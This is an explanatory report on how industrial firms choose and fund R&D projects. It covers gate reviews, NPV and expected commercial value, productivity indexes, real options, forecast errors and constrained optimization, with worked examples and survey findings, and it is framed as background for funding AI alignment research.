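# How industrial firms manage R&amp;D portfolios, and what their record implies for funding AI alignment research

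## What an R&amp;D portfolio is and how firms decide on it

An R&D portfolio is the set of research and development projects that a firm funds at one time. Portfolio management means repeatedly deciding which projects to start, continue, speed up or stop, and how to divide money and staff among them. In *Portfolio Management*, a handbook chapter from about 2001, Cooper and Edgett include three activities under the term: periodically reviewing all projects together, deciding whether to continue or stop individual projects, and setting a product strategy with spending attached.

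Academics have proposed methods for choosing an R&D portfolio since the 1960s, and researchers have surveyed firms about how they choose in practice. Grantmakers who fund AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also have to divide a limited budget among projects whose results are hard to predict. Firms' experience is one source of evidence on whether an explicit formula helps.

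### Why the decision is hard

Managers choose projects using forecasts, which are least reliable at the start, when managers must make the main choices. An early sales figure may be a guess from the sales force, according to *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (Cooper and Sommer, 2023). Managers get firmer evidence only later, when customers react to prototypes. Because projects are at different stages, a firm may have to compare a tested prototype with an idea on paper, about which it knows far less. *Project Portfolio Selection Techniques* (Archer and Ghasemzadeh, 1996) adds that uncertainty tends to shrink as work proceeds, but that a firm can rarely judge the market risk until the project ends.

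Nikpayam, Schlapp and Fleischmann (2025) argue in *Constructing New Product Development Portfolios with Internal and External Projects* that firms that consider outside projects alongside their own often judge their own less reliably and, as a result, choose worse projects.

Projects also draw on the same people. Cooper's *Unlocking "Pipeline Gridlock"* (2021) describes Acme, a company with 16 major projects. The project leaders had reasonably asked for the equivalent of 60.7 full-time staff, but Acme had 26. Almost every project ran short of people, while two projects with executive sponsors took up 66% of the staff.

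A committee often chooses the portfolio, and its members represent departments with their own needs. Archer and Ghasemzadeh ask how a firm should weigh giving every department at least one project against funding the projects that matter most to its strategy. Some projects also depend on others. For example, an information system for executives may first need several transaction-processing systems, each useful in its own right. With 100 candidate projects, each either in or out, there are 2^100 possible portfolios, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

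### Gates and portfolio reviews

Firms make the decision in stages. Planview's *Best Practices for Implementing a Gated New Product Development Process*, a software vendor's guide, lists the stages of a new product as discovery, scoping, building a business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. Before a project enters its next stage, senior managers hold a scheduled review, called a gate, where they either approve that one project for the stage or stop it.

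Cooper and Sommer describe a gate meeting that begins with a check that the team has done the required work and has the main risks under control. The managers then judge the project's value from that point on, ignoring money already spent. Finally, they decide whether to approve the project and, if they do, commit people and money to it. Cooper calls an approval without staff "hollow", because nothing then limits how many projects managers can approve. A project can be on time and within budget and still deserve to be stopped because its market has gone, so a gate is not a progress check.

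Firms believe decision gates are the part of portfolio management they do best. Menke (2013), in *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective*, collected self-assessments on 50 recommended practices from 44 organizations, 27 of which managed R&D projects. The score for each practice multiplied how often an organization followed it by how well. Decision gates had the highest average score, 73%. However, these ratings came mostly from the people who ran the process, and the outcomes look less impressive. Cooper and Sommer put the success rate at about 60% for products that managers have approved for launch, but closer to 25% for projects entering development. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the Product Development and Management Association, gives 30% for the latter. A low rate doesn't prove that managers choose badly, since one large success can pay for several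 failures.

A portfolio review is a periodic meeting where managers look at all projects together. Cooper and Edgett describe two ways to combine these reviews with gates.

Where gates dominate, managers make the main decisions one project at a time. They judge whether a project passes on its own merits, then compare it with a ranked list of active and waiting projects to decide whether it gets resources now or goes on hold. A portfolio review once or twice a year checks the overall result and changes little if the gates work well. Cooper and Edgett recommend this arrangement for large firms in mature businesses, and report that it is most common in science-based industries and where projects are long.

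Where portfolio reviews dominate, all projects past an early gate compete with each other about four times a year. Managers approve the projects they must do, kill those they won't, then rank the rest and fund them in order until resources run out. They adjust the list if the mix looks wrong. They use the gates mainly to confirm that each project is on schedule, within budget and still sound. This arrangement suits software and electronics firms, whose markets can shift within months.

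Managers find it easier to set priorities when they review all projects together, and when they review a single project at a gate, it isn't obvious where to take resources from. But a quarterly review of all projects can take days of senior managers' time, and it leaves less time to examine each one. A team may also lose its project without being there to defend it.

### What a project is worth

Both kinds of meeting need some measure of a project's value. The standard financial measure is net present value (NPV), which rests on discounting. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in the future, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. For a firm that could earn 10% a year elsewhere, $1 million due in five years is worth $1 million ÷ 1.1^5 today, or about $621,000. NPV is the sum of a project's future cash flows, with costs as negative numbers, each discounted in this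 way:

NPV = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here CFₜ is the cash flow in year t and r is the discount rate. Suppose a project costs $5 million now and brings in $4 million after two years and another $4 million after three. At a 10% discount rate, its NPV is about $1.3 million. If the same income arrives five years later, the NPV falls to about −$1.1 million, so discounting greatly reduces the NPV of research with distant payoffs. The calculation excludes money already spent, since no decision can recover it.

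An NPV calculated as if success were certain overstates the value of a risky project. Firms usually adjust for this with two probabilities: the probability of technical success, which is the chance that the R&D produces something that works, and the probability of commercial success, which is the chance that a working product then sells. If these are 50% and 60%, the project has a 30% chance of succeeding overall, and discounted earnings of $20 million have an expected value of $6 million before costs. A firm whose project fails in the laboratory never pays for a launch, so expected commercial value (ECV) weights the cost of each stage by the probability that the project reaches it.

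Errors in the underlying forecasts carry over into all these figures. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1997), in *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, report one executive's objection that multiplying two very uncertain probabilities will always penalize bolder projects. The calculation is fair if the probabilities are right, but the objection is reasonable where cautious managers set both too low.

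Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, is one of the few firms to have released a comparison of forecast and actual NPV. The average error was about a factor of two, but accounts conflict on whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Cooper and Sommer write that the forecasts were less than half the actual NPV. Cooper, citing the same 2007 conference presentation in a 2021 article, writes that the actual NPV was half the forecast.

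### Four goals that conflict

Firms want more from a portfolio than value. For their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues interviewed managers at 35 leading firms, chosen for experience rather than at random, and found three broad goals. Cooper and Edgett later listed a fourth.

- Value means the highest total worth for the money spent. Worth need not be purely financial: Cooper and Sommer, in *Value-Based Strategy-Reward-Win Portfolio Management for New Products*, argue that it should now include effects such as a smaller carbon footprint.
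- Balance means a suitable mix of long and short projects, risky and safe ones, and different markets and technologies.
- Strategic fit means that projects and spending match the firm's strategy. Business writers call this "alignment", a usage unrelated to AI alignment.
- The right number of projects is a number that the available staff and money can carry. Menke treats this as a separate job, the management of shared people, facilities and budget once projects are under way.

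Cooper and colleagues warn that the portfolio with the highest NPV may consist mostly of short, safe projects or depend too heavily on one market. For example, suppose a firm has $10 million to spend and four candidate projects, with expected values that already account for all costs and chances of failure.

| Project | Kind | Cost ($ million) | Expected value ($ million) | Value per dollar of cost |
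|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upgrade to product X, on sale next year | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | Upgrade to product Y, on sale next year | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | Another upgrade to product Y, on sale next year | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| D | New technology, on sale in eight years | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The most valuable set the firm can afford is B and C, worth $18 million. Both are upgrades to product Y, so a fall in demand for it would hurt both. Choosing them would also leave the firm with nothing in development for later years. A and D also cost $10 million together and give the firm one near-term project and one long-term one, but they are worth only $16 million. Managers cannot tell from the table whether the better balance is worth giving up $2 million.

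### Ranking and optimizing

Firms use several kinds of methods to pursue these goals. The most common is financial ranking, in which a firm orders projects by a financial figure and funds them from the top until the money runs out. In a scoring model, managers rate each project on a list of criteria, then weight the ratings and add them into one score. A bubble chart plots projects on two axes, often reward and chance of success, with circle size showing spending. A firm that uses strategic buckets reserves shares of its budget for different kinds of projects before it compares individual ones. Constrained optimization computes which set of projects has the highest total value within the budget and other limits.

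*Recent Advances in R&D Benefit Measurement and Project Selection Methods* (Baker and Freeland, 1975) separates methods for measuring a project's benefit from methods for allocating resources among projects. Financial ranking is a shortcut from the first to the second, in which the firm values each project alone and then funds projects in rank order. In the example, project A ranks first by both expected value and value per dollar. Funding A leaves $4 million, too little for B or C. If the firm then funds D, it has A and D, worth $16 million. Constrained optimization compares whole sets of projects and selects B and C, worth $18 million. Ranking happens to give the better-balanced set here, but neither method accounts for balance unless someone adds a rule for it.

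The $2 million gap arises because projects are all or nothing. If the firm could buy four-fifths of B, ranking by value per dollar would give the highest possible total, $19.2 million. Archer and Ghasemzadeh contrast this with financial portfolios, where fractional holdings are possible. For projects they describe 0-1 integer programming, which gives each project i a variable xᵢ equal to 1 if the firm funds it and 0 if not. With values vᵢ, costs cᵢ and budget B, the problem is:

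maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Further conditions can express staff limits or a rule that one project may go ahead only if another does. Some budgets can be adjusted more gradually. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection of NPD Programs Using Marginal Returns*, on new product development, assumes that a firm can adjust spending this way for whole product lines, and so can compare what the next dollar would add in each.

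Ranking projects by value per unit of the scarce resource can come close to the optimum. Cooper and colleagues tested this rule on random sets of projects and found that it worked very well, though they gave no figures. When one budget is the only limit, the chosen portfolio falls short of the optimum by at most the value of the first project that does not fit, so the loss is small if each project is small relative to the budget. This guarantee does not hold when projects depend on one another or when several resources are scarce at once.

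Mean-variance optimization, which comes from stock investing, adds a penalty for risk. The firm maximizes expected value minus λ times the variance of the total return, where λ expresses how strongly it dislikes risk. The variance depends on how project outcomes move together. Suppose each project in the example has a standard deviation of $6 million. If B and C are independent, their combined variance is 36 + 36 = 72. If they have a correlation of 0.8, because both rely on demand for product Y, it is 72 + 2 × 0.8 × 36 = 129.6. With λ at 0.05, and A and D assumed independent, A and D score 16 − 3.6 = 12.4. B and C score higher than that if they are independent (14.4) but lower if they are correlated (11.5). To choose between the pairs, the firm would have to estimate the correlation between B and C before either upgrade exists.

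Business writers often don't distinguish ranking from constrained optimization. Cooper and Edgett write of their ranked lists that "the value in terms of that objective is thus maximized", and Cooper makes the same claim for ranking by value per unit of scarce resource. Menke gives the "Efficient Frontier" as an example of maximizing return, although in finance the term means the best expected return at each level of risk. The distinction matters for reading the surveys because the "financial methods" in Cooper and Edgett's results are figures such as NPV, ECV, return on investment and payback period, which firms use to rate and rank single projects. The performance of those firms is therefore evidence about ranking, but very little evidence about either kind of optimization.

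## Ranking projects by expected financial return

The simplest financial ranking orders projects by NPV, which each team has usually already calculated for its business case. Cooper and Edgett object that this ignores the chance of failure. It also ignores how much of the budget each project uses, so one large project can displace several smaller ones that would earn more together. And it treats funding as an all-or-nothing commitment, although managers can stop a project at any gate. ECV accounts for the chance of failure and the option to stop. The productivity index accounts for both of these and for each project's use of the budget.

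### Expected commercial value

ECV comes from a decision tree, a diagram that sets out a project's choices and chance events in order: development, the technical result, the launch and the commercial result. Cooper and colleagues found this formula in use at English China Clay, a large supplier of industrial materials:

ECV = [(NPV × Pcs × SI − C) × Pts − D]

- NPV here is the present value of the project's earnings after launch, before subtracting the costs of development and launch.
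- Pcs is the probability of commercial success, assuming that the technology works.
- SI is a weight for strategic importance, which managers set at 1, 2 or 3.
- C is the cost of the launch, including capital such as new plant.
- Pts is the probability of technical success.
- D is the development cost still to be paid.

Suppose a project has an NPV of $40 million, an SI of 1 and $4 million of development left. It has a 50% chance of technical success, after which it would cost $5 million to launch and have a 60% chance of commercial success. If the technology works, the project is worth 40 × 0.6 − 5 = $19 million. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of technical success gives $9.5 million, and subtracting the development cost leaves an ECV of $5.5 million.

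Some firms use a simpler calculation, multiplying the NPV by both probabilities and subtracting all the costs. This gives 40 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 9 = $3 million. The result is $2.5 million too low because it subtracts the full launch cost, which the firm has only a 50% chance of paying.

The strategic weight is harder to defend. Raising SI from 1 to 2 more than triples the same project's ECV, from $5.5 million to $17.5 million, because the weight multiplies the earnings but not the costs. An SI of 3 raises it to $29.5 million. The weighted ECV is no longer an amount of money that anyone expects to earn. A firm could instead leave SI at 1 and consider strategic importance separately, which would at least show how much money it was giving up for strategy.

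### Dividing by the scarce resource

To rank projects by value per unit of a scarce resource, a firm divides each project's ECV by the amount of that resource it needs. English China Clay was short of capital, so it divided by each project's capital cost. Other firms divide by development money or staff time, and the choice of resource can reverse the ranking. The table below compares the project from the example, called "new product", with two other invented projects. Amounts are in millions of dollars, SI is 1, and the whole launch cost counts as capital.

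| Project | NPV | Pcs | Launch cost | Pts | Development cost | ECV | ECV ÷ development cost | ECV ÷ launch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 4.3 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| New product | 40 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| New technology | 200 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 10.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The new technology ranks first if development money is scarce and last if capital is. Dividing by the full launch cost makes sense if the firm must reserve that capital for every project at the outset. If it spends capital only on projects whose technology works, the new technology has a 20% chance of needing $10 million, so it will use $2 million on average. Its ratio is then 5.0, which puts it first again, ahead of the upgrade at 2.4 and the new product at 2.2. A firm that divides by the full cost without needing to reserve it therefore ranks risky projects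 lower than their value justifies.

The productivity index also divides expected value by the resource still needed. Cooper and colleagues saw it in use at an American medical products firm and a British nuclear firm, and give the formula as:

PI = (V × Pts − R) / R

V is what the project is worth if the technology works, and R is the remaining R&D spending. For the new product, the ratio is (19 × 0.5 − 4) / 4 = 1.38, the same as ECV divided by development cost.

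Cooper and Edgett later described a different calculation, which subtracts R from V before multiplying by Pts. That gives (19 − 4) × 0.5 / 4 = 1.88. It counts only half the development cost, although the firm pays all of it whether or not the technology works. The mistake favors projects that are less likely to succeed. It raises the new technology's index from 2.50 to 3.30, but the upgrade's only from 2.15 to 2.25. Two firms that say they use a productivity index may therefore rank the same projects differently.

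Cooper and Sommer use a simpler version, NPV divided by the dollars or person-days needed to finish, and recommend recalculating it throughout a project. In their fictional example, Project Delta starts with an NPV of $16,700 per remaining person-day, and managers expect this ratio to rise as the work gets done. In month seven, customers show little enthusiasm for early prototypes and some tasks take longer than planned. The ratio falls, and managers call an immediate gate meeting.

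The index rises as a project nears completion, even if its prospects stay the same. If the firm had already spent $3 million of the new product's $4 million cost, and the product still had a 50% chance of technical success, its index would be (9.5 − 1) / 1 = 8.5. That is the right figure for deciding how to spend the next dollar, but it means that new ideas will usually rank below nearly finished projects. A firm that ranks them all together may therefore start very few new ones.

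### How far forecasts miss

Errors in the inputs can easily change these results. If the new product's NPV turned out to be $20 million instead of $40 million, its ECV would be −$0.5 million. Procter & Gamble's average error was also about a factor of two, and older studies suggest that this is fairly typical.

*Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) describes 57 new products and processes from one of the largest American firms. During the 1960s and 1970s, the firm forecast the discounted profit from each innovation a year after development ended, then revised the forecast every year. Revisions had become small by the ninth year, so Mansfield treated that year's forecast as the actual profit. The first forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or more for 62% of products and 50% of processes. By the fifth year after development, those shares had fallen to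 15% and 6%.

The first forecasts explained only 14% of the variation in profits from new products, compared with 87% for new processes. This may be because a firm uses a new process in its own plants, so it has less need to guess what customers will buy. The firm's first forecasts did not improve over the period. The firm also made them after development, when the technology already worked, whereas managers who rank projects at the start must also guess whether the technology will work.

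*Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&amp;D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) compared forecasts made when managers first approved projects with the outcomes of 144 projects in five industrial laboratories. Even the most accurate initial estimates of total cost explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs. In one chemical laboratory, a quarter of projects cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. Two laboratories had also estimated each project's chances of success, but these estimates were little help in distinguishing successful projects from failures. Laboratories typically spent more than half their development money on projects that did not lead to a commercially successful product.

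The evidence on probabilities is thin, since the test of commercial forecasts in one of the two laboratories covered just 20 projects. Managers had also approved every project in the sample, so comparing them can't show whether the managers' estimates helped them reject worse proposals.

Newer evidence relies mostly on what firms say about their own forecasts. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* reports an average accuracy of 58%, ranging from 72% for cost improvements to 40% for products new to the world. Surveys of chief financial officers reported in *Presidential Address*, a paper on corporate finance, indicate that companies' internal forecasts are miscalibrated and that companies trust them only about two years ahead, which is before many R&D projects earn anything.

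*Behavioral reasons for new product failure* links overconfidence to sales forecasts that prove too high. It attributes the shortfall to overconfident managers charging too much, which reduces demand. *Evaluating the Capacity of Standard Investment Appraisal Methods* (Akalu, 2002) surveyed large companies and project professionals in Britain and the Netherlands. Of the respondents who reported gaps of more than 30% between estimated and actual project values, 75% used NPV. This is weak evidence against NPV, because only 14% of respondents relied on it alone, and firms may choose it for projects that are harder to forecast.

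Ranking also worsens the effect of forecast errors. If ten projects are equally valuable and managers misjudge each at random, the projects they overrate most will top the list. A firm that funds from the top should therefore expect its projects to earn less than forecast, even if its forecasts are right on average. Poor forecasts may be one reason firms that rely mainly on financial methods rate their own portfolios lower.

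A firm can at least measure its own errors. Meadows and Marquis suggest using the record of completed projects to put a range around each new estimate. In the chemical laboratory just mentioned, 38% of projects had cost no more than their estimates, so a manager there given a $10,000 estimate could assume a 38% chance of staying within it and a 25% chance of spending more than $24,000. Managers can then judge how much to trust an estimate, although the method does not make the estimate more accurate.

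Trying to forecast may still be worthwhile. Mansfield reports that in 20 chemical, drug, petroleum and electronics firms, projects were more likely to succeed, both technically and commercially, where the firm assessed their economic potential early. Mansfield attributes this to some firms letting projects run too long before asking whether they will be profitable. But well-run firms may both assess projects earlier and succeed more often, so the pattern doesn't prove that early assessment helps. An oil company in the same report went much further, using separate technical, economic and market models for each innovation. It later abandoned them, partly because it could not predict how it would use the results of its research.

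Discounted cash flow is still the usual valuation method, used by 83% of organizations in the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026). The three measures that the surveyed organizations valued most for decisions were NPV, return on investment and the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project's NPV would be zero.

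### Real options

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a set price. According to *Real Options Analysis*, Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977 for applying option pricing theory to non-financial assets. In an R&D project, the options are choices that managers can postpone until they know more, such as whether to wait, stop or expand. ECV already includes the option to stop when the technology fails.

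Another option could make the new product worth more. Suppose that, once the technology works, the firm can pay $1 million for a market test that reveals for certain whether the product will sell. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the firm launches it and gains $40 million − $5 million = $35 million. Otherwise, the firm cancels the launch. If the technology works, the project is then worth 0.6 × $35 million − $1 million = $20 million, compared with $19 million without the test. This raises the project's ECV from $5.5 million to $6 million.

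That increase depends on managers canceling the project if the test goes badly. If they launch regardless of the result, they have wasted the $1 million and the ECV falls to $5 million. *Reality Check for Real Options* argues more generally that the method exaggerates an option's value if the company lacks the discipline to end a failing project promptly. The concern is realistic, since Cooper and colleagues describe an internal audit at a large consumer firm in which only 12% of 60 projects had faced rigorous decisions about whether to continue.

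Few firms say they use real options. *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of chief financial officers in Norway, Denmark and Sweden and collects the results of earlier surveys. The table gives the Scandinavian result and the main earlier ones.

| Year published | Firms surveyed | Responses | Share using real options |
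|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Britain's FTSE 100 | 44 | 0% |
| 2001 | US firms with managers in a financial executives' association | 392 | 27% |
| 2002 | US Fortune 1000 | 205 | 11% |
| 2003 | Sweden's 500 largest | 129 | 0% |
| 2004 | Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France | 313 | 29% to 53%, by country |
| 2007 | US Fortune 1000 | 279 | 14% |
| 2011 | Firms on the Toronto Stock Exchange | 214 | 17% |
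| 2015 | Largest firms in Norway, Denmark and Sweden | 384 | 6% |

The two surveys with the highest figures, from 2001 and 2004, had response rates of 9% and 5%. In the 2002, 2007, 2011 and 2015 surveys, between 20% and 33% of firms replied, and use ranged from 6% to 17%. These lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because managers who like sophisticated methods may be more willing to answer questions about them. By comparison, CFO magazine reported that more than 85% of firms in the 2002 survey, by Ryan and Ryan, used NPV for at least three in four decisions.

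Research-intensive firms use real options more. In a Scandinavian sample, 20% of firms that spent over 8% of revenue on R&D used real options, compared with 3% of firms that spent under 1%. But the high-spending group had only 30 firms, and seven firms in the whole sample applied the method to R&D, fewer than applied it to mergers and acquisitions. None of the 23 users made it their main technique, and 21 also used NPV.

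Horn and colleagues found that 70% of respondents were unfamiliar with real options, so most non-users had not considered the method. Among non-users who did know it, 58% said that it required too much sophistication, 7% said that they lacked support from top management, and only 2% thought that it encouraged too much risk. Others called it a "black box" or considered ordinary discounted cash flow good enough. Some public-sector firms had little use for it because politicians or officials set the size and timing of their investments. Managers in the 2011 Canadian survey, since reposted in *Management views on real options in capital budgeting* (Saadi, Baker and Dutta, 2023), also blamed a lack of expertise.

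Some firms that tried real options gave them up. The magazine CFO cites a survey of 451 executives by the consultancy Bain, in which 9% used real options in 2000 and 32% of users abandoned them that year. The average abandonment rate for the 25 management tools in the survey was 11%. But the 32% represents only about 13 firms.

The surveys may also miss simple forms of real options analysis. A firm that calculates ECV, or simply plans to stop a project if a test goes badly, is reasoning about options even if its finance chief answers "no" when asked whether the firm uses them. Of the Scandinavian users who named their techniques, two-thirds used decision trees, the same tool that produces ECV, and only a third used Black-Scholes, a formula designed for pricing stock options. Seven of the Scandinavian firms said they used real options only as a way of thinking.

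### Do the formulas punish bold projects?

Multiplying two uncertain probabilities does not always penalize bolder projects, though an executive told Cooper and colleagues that it does. The new technology in the table has only an 8% chance of succeeding both technically and commercially, yet it has the highest ECV of the three projects because success would be worth so much. If its chance of technical success were 5% instead of 20%, its ECV would be −$0.5 million. A firm that cared only about expected returns would then be right to turn it down, but ranking by NPV would still put it first.

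Uncertainty about a probability is not in itself a reason to lower it. If managers think the chance of technical success is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, they can use 20% and get the correct expected value. Using averages is less accurate when the same unknown affects the chances of both technical and commercial success. Suppose the new technology's chances of technical and commercial success are either 15% and 30% or 25% and 50%, with each pair equally likely. Its ECV is $3.5 million in the first case and $18.5 million in the second, an average of $11 million. Using the average probabilities gives $10 million, so the usual calculation slightly undervalues this bold project.

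Biased estimates can do far more damage. If cautious managers cut both of the new technology's probabilities by a quarter, from 40% to 30% and from 20% to 15%, its ECV drops from $10 million to $3.5 million, below the upgrade's.

The available evidence on technical forecasts suggests that managers are too optimistic about difficult technology rather than too pessimistic. Mansfield reports on 79 completed projects at a drug laboratory, where the average estimated chance of technical completion was 81% and the actual rate was 76%. Managers overstated the risk of failure for small advances and understated it for medium and large ones. Meadows and Marquis cite an earlier study of 26 military development programs, in which costs came to 1.4 times the estimate for small technological advances and 3.4 times for large ones. Both kinds of error make bold projects look better than they are. These figures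 are old and come from a few organizations.

Profit forecasts are harder to interpret. The large firm in Mansfield's report underestimated the profits of its most successful innovations and overestimated those of its least successful. Any imperfect forecast will tend to show this pattern when someone sorts projects by how they turned out, because the most profitable ones include those that had unexpected good luck. To show a bias against big winners, a study would have to group projects by how bold they looked when managers chose them.

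Bold projects can also rank too low because the calculation omits the later projects they might make possible. Suppose a project costs $4 million and is expected to earn $3 million, but has a 20% chance of leading to a second project worth $10 million. A firm that counts only the first product's sales will expect to lose $1 million and reject the project. Including the chance of the second project adds $2 million, which makes the expected return a gain of $1 million.

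Firms can also count the same risk twice. Cooper and Edgett list a higher discount rate and explicit probabilities as alternative ways to allow for risk. Using both penalizes distant payoffs heavily. Earnings of $100 million in eight years are worth about $47 million today at a 10% discount rate, but $23 million at 20%. If the firm has raised the rate because the project might fail, it should not also multiply the $23 million by the chance of success.

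Correcting for omissions gives a project's supporters room to exaggerate. Kulatilaka, who co-wrote a book on real options, warns in *Reality Check for Real Options* that "you can make any project look good if you build in enough options". One safeguard is to count a follow-on project only if its supporters state its cost, its chance of arising and the result that would lead them to drop it.

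## Optimization models and why firms rarely use them

A firm that ranks projects by productivity index judges each one separately. Constrained optimization lets it compare whole sets of projects, but few firms have used this method to choose R&D projects.

### What the models need

Basic constrained optimization needs the same information as ranking: a value vᵢ and a cost cᵢ for each project, and a budget B. It represents each funding decision as a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if project i is funded and 0 otherwise, which lets a modeler add rules that a ranked list cannot express. If projects 1 and 2 cannot both go into the same product, the rule is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If project 2 needs the results of project 1, the rule is x₂ ≤ x₁.

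Projects can also be worth more or less together than apart. Suppose two projects would earn an extra $2 million if the firm completed both. The modeler adds 2y to the total value, where y is 0 or 1, and requires y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂, so that the bonus counts only if the firm funds both. If the projects would take $2 million of sales from each other, the modeler subtracts 2y and requires y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1.

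Someone has to estimate each of these effects. Among n projects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 15 pairs for 6 projects, 435 for 30 and 3,160 for 80. In the basic problem, managers can ignore most pairs and assume that the values simply add up. Mean-variance optimization, which penalizes risk, needs a number for every pair:

maximize Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼxᵢxⱼ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

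Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of project i's return, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the returns of projects i and j (1 when i and j are the same project), and λ is the weight on risk, as before. A firm with 80 candidate projects would need 80 values, 80 standard deviations and 3,160 correlations, as well as the project costs.

Investors can estimate the correlations between stocks from past prices, but an R&D project has no price history, so managers would have to guess its correlations with other projects. Their guesses could easily contradict each other. For example, if projects A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Even in stock investing, errors in the estimates can cancel most of the gain from optimizing rather than dividing the money equally.

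A firm can reduce the work by assuming that project outcomes are correlated only because of a few shared causes, such as the oil price or demand for one product. With three independent causes, managers of 80 projects would need to estimate 240 sensitivities, one for each project and cause, instead of 3,160 correlations. The estimates would still be guesses, but managers could discuss them more easily.

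### What optimizing adds in a small example

Cooper and Sommer give figures, simplified from a real portfolio review, for six projects at a company they call Clay Products. The company had $1.5 million a quarter to spend on new products, but the six projects needed $2.6 million.

| Project | NPV ($ million) | Cost per quarter ($ million) | NPV per dollar of quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Opaque Sheet | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
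| PE Filler-1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Mineral Replacement | 2.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| Drilling Fluid | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Cosmetic Grade | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Adsorbant-100 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Six projects make only 64 possible sets, so it is easy to check them all. The next table compares the best set with the sets chosen using two rankings, at the company's actual budget and three invented ones. Under each ranking, the company would fund projects in order, skipping any that no longer fit the budget.

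| Quarterly budget ($ million) | Total NPV, ranking by NPV | Total NPV, ranking by NPV per dollar | Highest possible NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 (actual) | 11.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 2.0 | 16.3 | 14.25 | 16.3 |
| 2.3 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

With a budget of $1.5 million, a firm ranking projects by NPV would fund Drilling Fluid and Super-Opaque Sheet, worth $11.5 million together. If it ranked them by NPV per dollar, it would fund the top three projects, skip Drilling Fluid as too expensive, and spend the last $0.2 million on Cosmetic Grade. That set is worth $14.1 million, and no other set that fits the budget is worth more. Ranking by NPV per dollar therefore adds $2.6 million, and an optimization model would add nothing further. Cooper and Sommer choose the same four projects by combining this ratio with a scorecard, which moves Cosmetic Grade ahead of Drilling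 Fluid.

With a budget of $2.0 million, ranking by NPV per dollar works less well. The firm would fund every project except Drilling Fluid and leave $0.4 million unspent. The best set is Drilling Fluid, Super-Opaque Sheet and PE Filler-1, which uses the whole budget and is worth $2.05 million more. Ranking by NPV alone also happens to select this set.

If the budget rises in steps of $0.1 million, ranking projects by NPV per dollar fails to find the best set only between $1.8 million and $2.2 million. In that range, the firm has almost enough money for Drilling Fluid after funding the three projects with better ratios. Optimizing is worthwhile when the remaining budget falls just short of what a large project needs. But a manager who noticed the unspent money could also find the better set by trying a few swaps.

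The gain also depends on the forecasts. If Drilling Fluid turned out to be worth less than $3.75 million, which is 35% below its forecast, the firm with $2.0 million would have done better to follow the ranking. Forecasts for new products are often wrong by more than 35%.

The table also understates what optimization can do, because it covers only one quarter. It divides a whole project's NPV by its cost for that quarter, so a project that needs two more years can look as cheap as one that needs six months. A fuller model would include each project's cost in every quarter and a separate budget limit for each quarter: Σᵢ cᵢₜxᵢ ≤ Bₜ for every quarter t. No single ratio can then rank the projects reliably, because a project might be cheap now and expensive later. Optimization is more useful here, but it also requires managers to make more forecasts.

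### How many firms use the models

Early surveys found that firms made almost no use of mathematical models to select projects. Clarke's literature review for the Canadian government, *Decision-Making in Technologically Based Organizations* (1974), cites a 1964 survey by Baker and Pound that found very little use of them. Clarke also quotes a later author who put the level of use in 1964 at "essentially nil". In a study of 36 firms published in 1968, Dean found that scoring models seemed to be the only mathematical models anyone had tried. A task force of the Industrial Research Institute, an association of companies that do R&D, found that most of the 27 large companies it looked at had formal selection procedures, but few used computerized models.

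Clarke cites a review by William Souder, who studied project selection and worked with the chemical company Monsanto. Souder found 41 models in the literature in 1969, and 14 of them had been applied to a real problem. A single trial was enough to count, so 14 overstates the number in regular use.

The clearest count of how many people use optimization models comes from *The Practice of Management Science in R&D Project Management* (Liberatore and Titus, 1983), which reports interviews with 40 people, mostly heads of R&D budgets, at 29 Fortune 500 companies. None reported using mathematical programming, which includes constrained optimization, to allocate R&D resources. They relied heavily on financial methods to select projects and thought these methods had a large effect on decisions.

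Liberatore and Titus chose the firms to cover a range of industries and regions, so the sample was not random. Even if it had been, finding no users among 29 firms would be compatible with about 10% of all large firms using the models. The survey therefore shows that use was rare but doesn't rule out a small group of committed users.

Later writers describe a similar situation. *Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* (Loch, Pich and colleagues, 2001) cites complaints about low adoption from 1978, 1992, 1993 and 1996, the last by Cabral-Cardoso and Payne. *The Handbook of Technology and Innovation Management* calls the gap between theory and practice "conspicuous and persistent", though it notes that firms have applied some quantitative models. More recently, *Evolving Strategy Using Innovation Portfolios*, a field study of how firms choose innovation projects, names scoring and balance diagrams as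 the most widely used methods.

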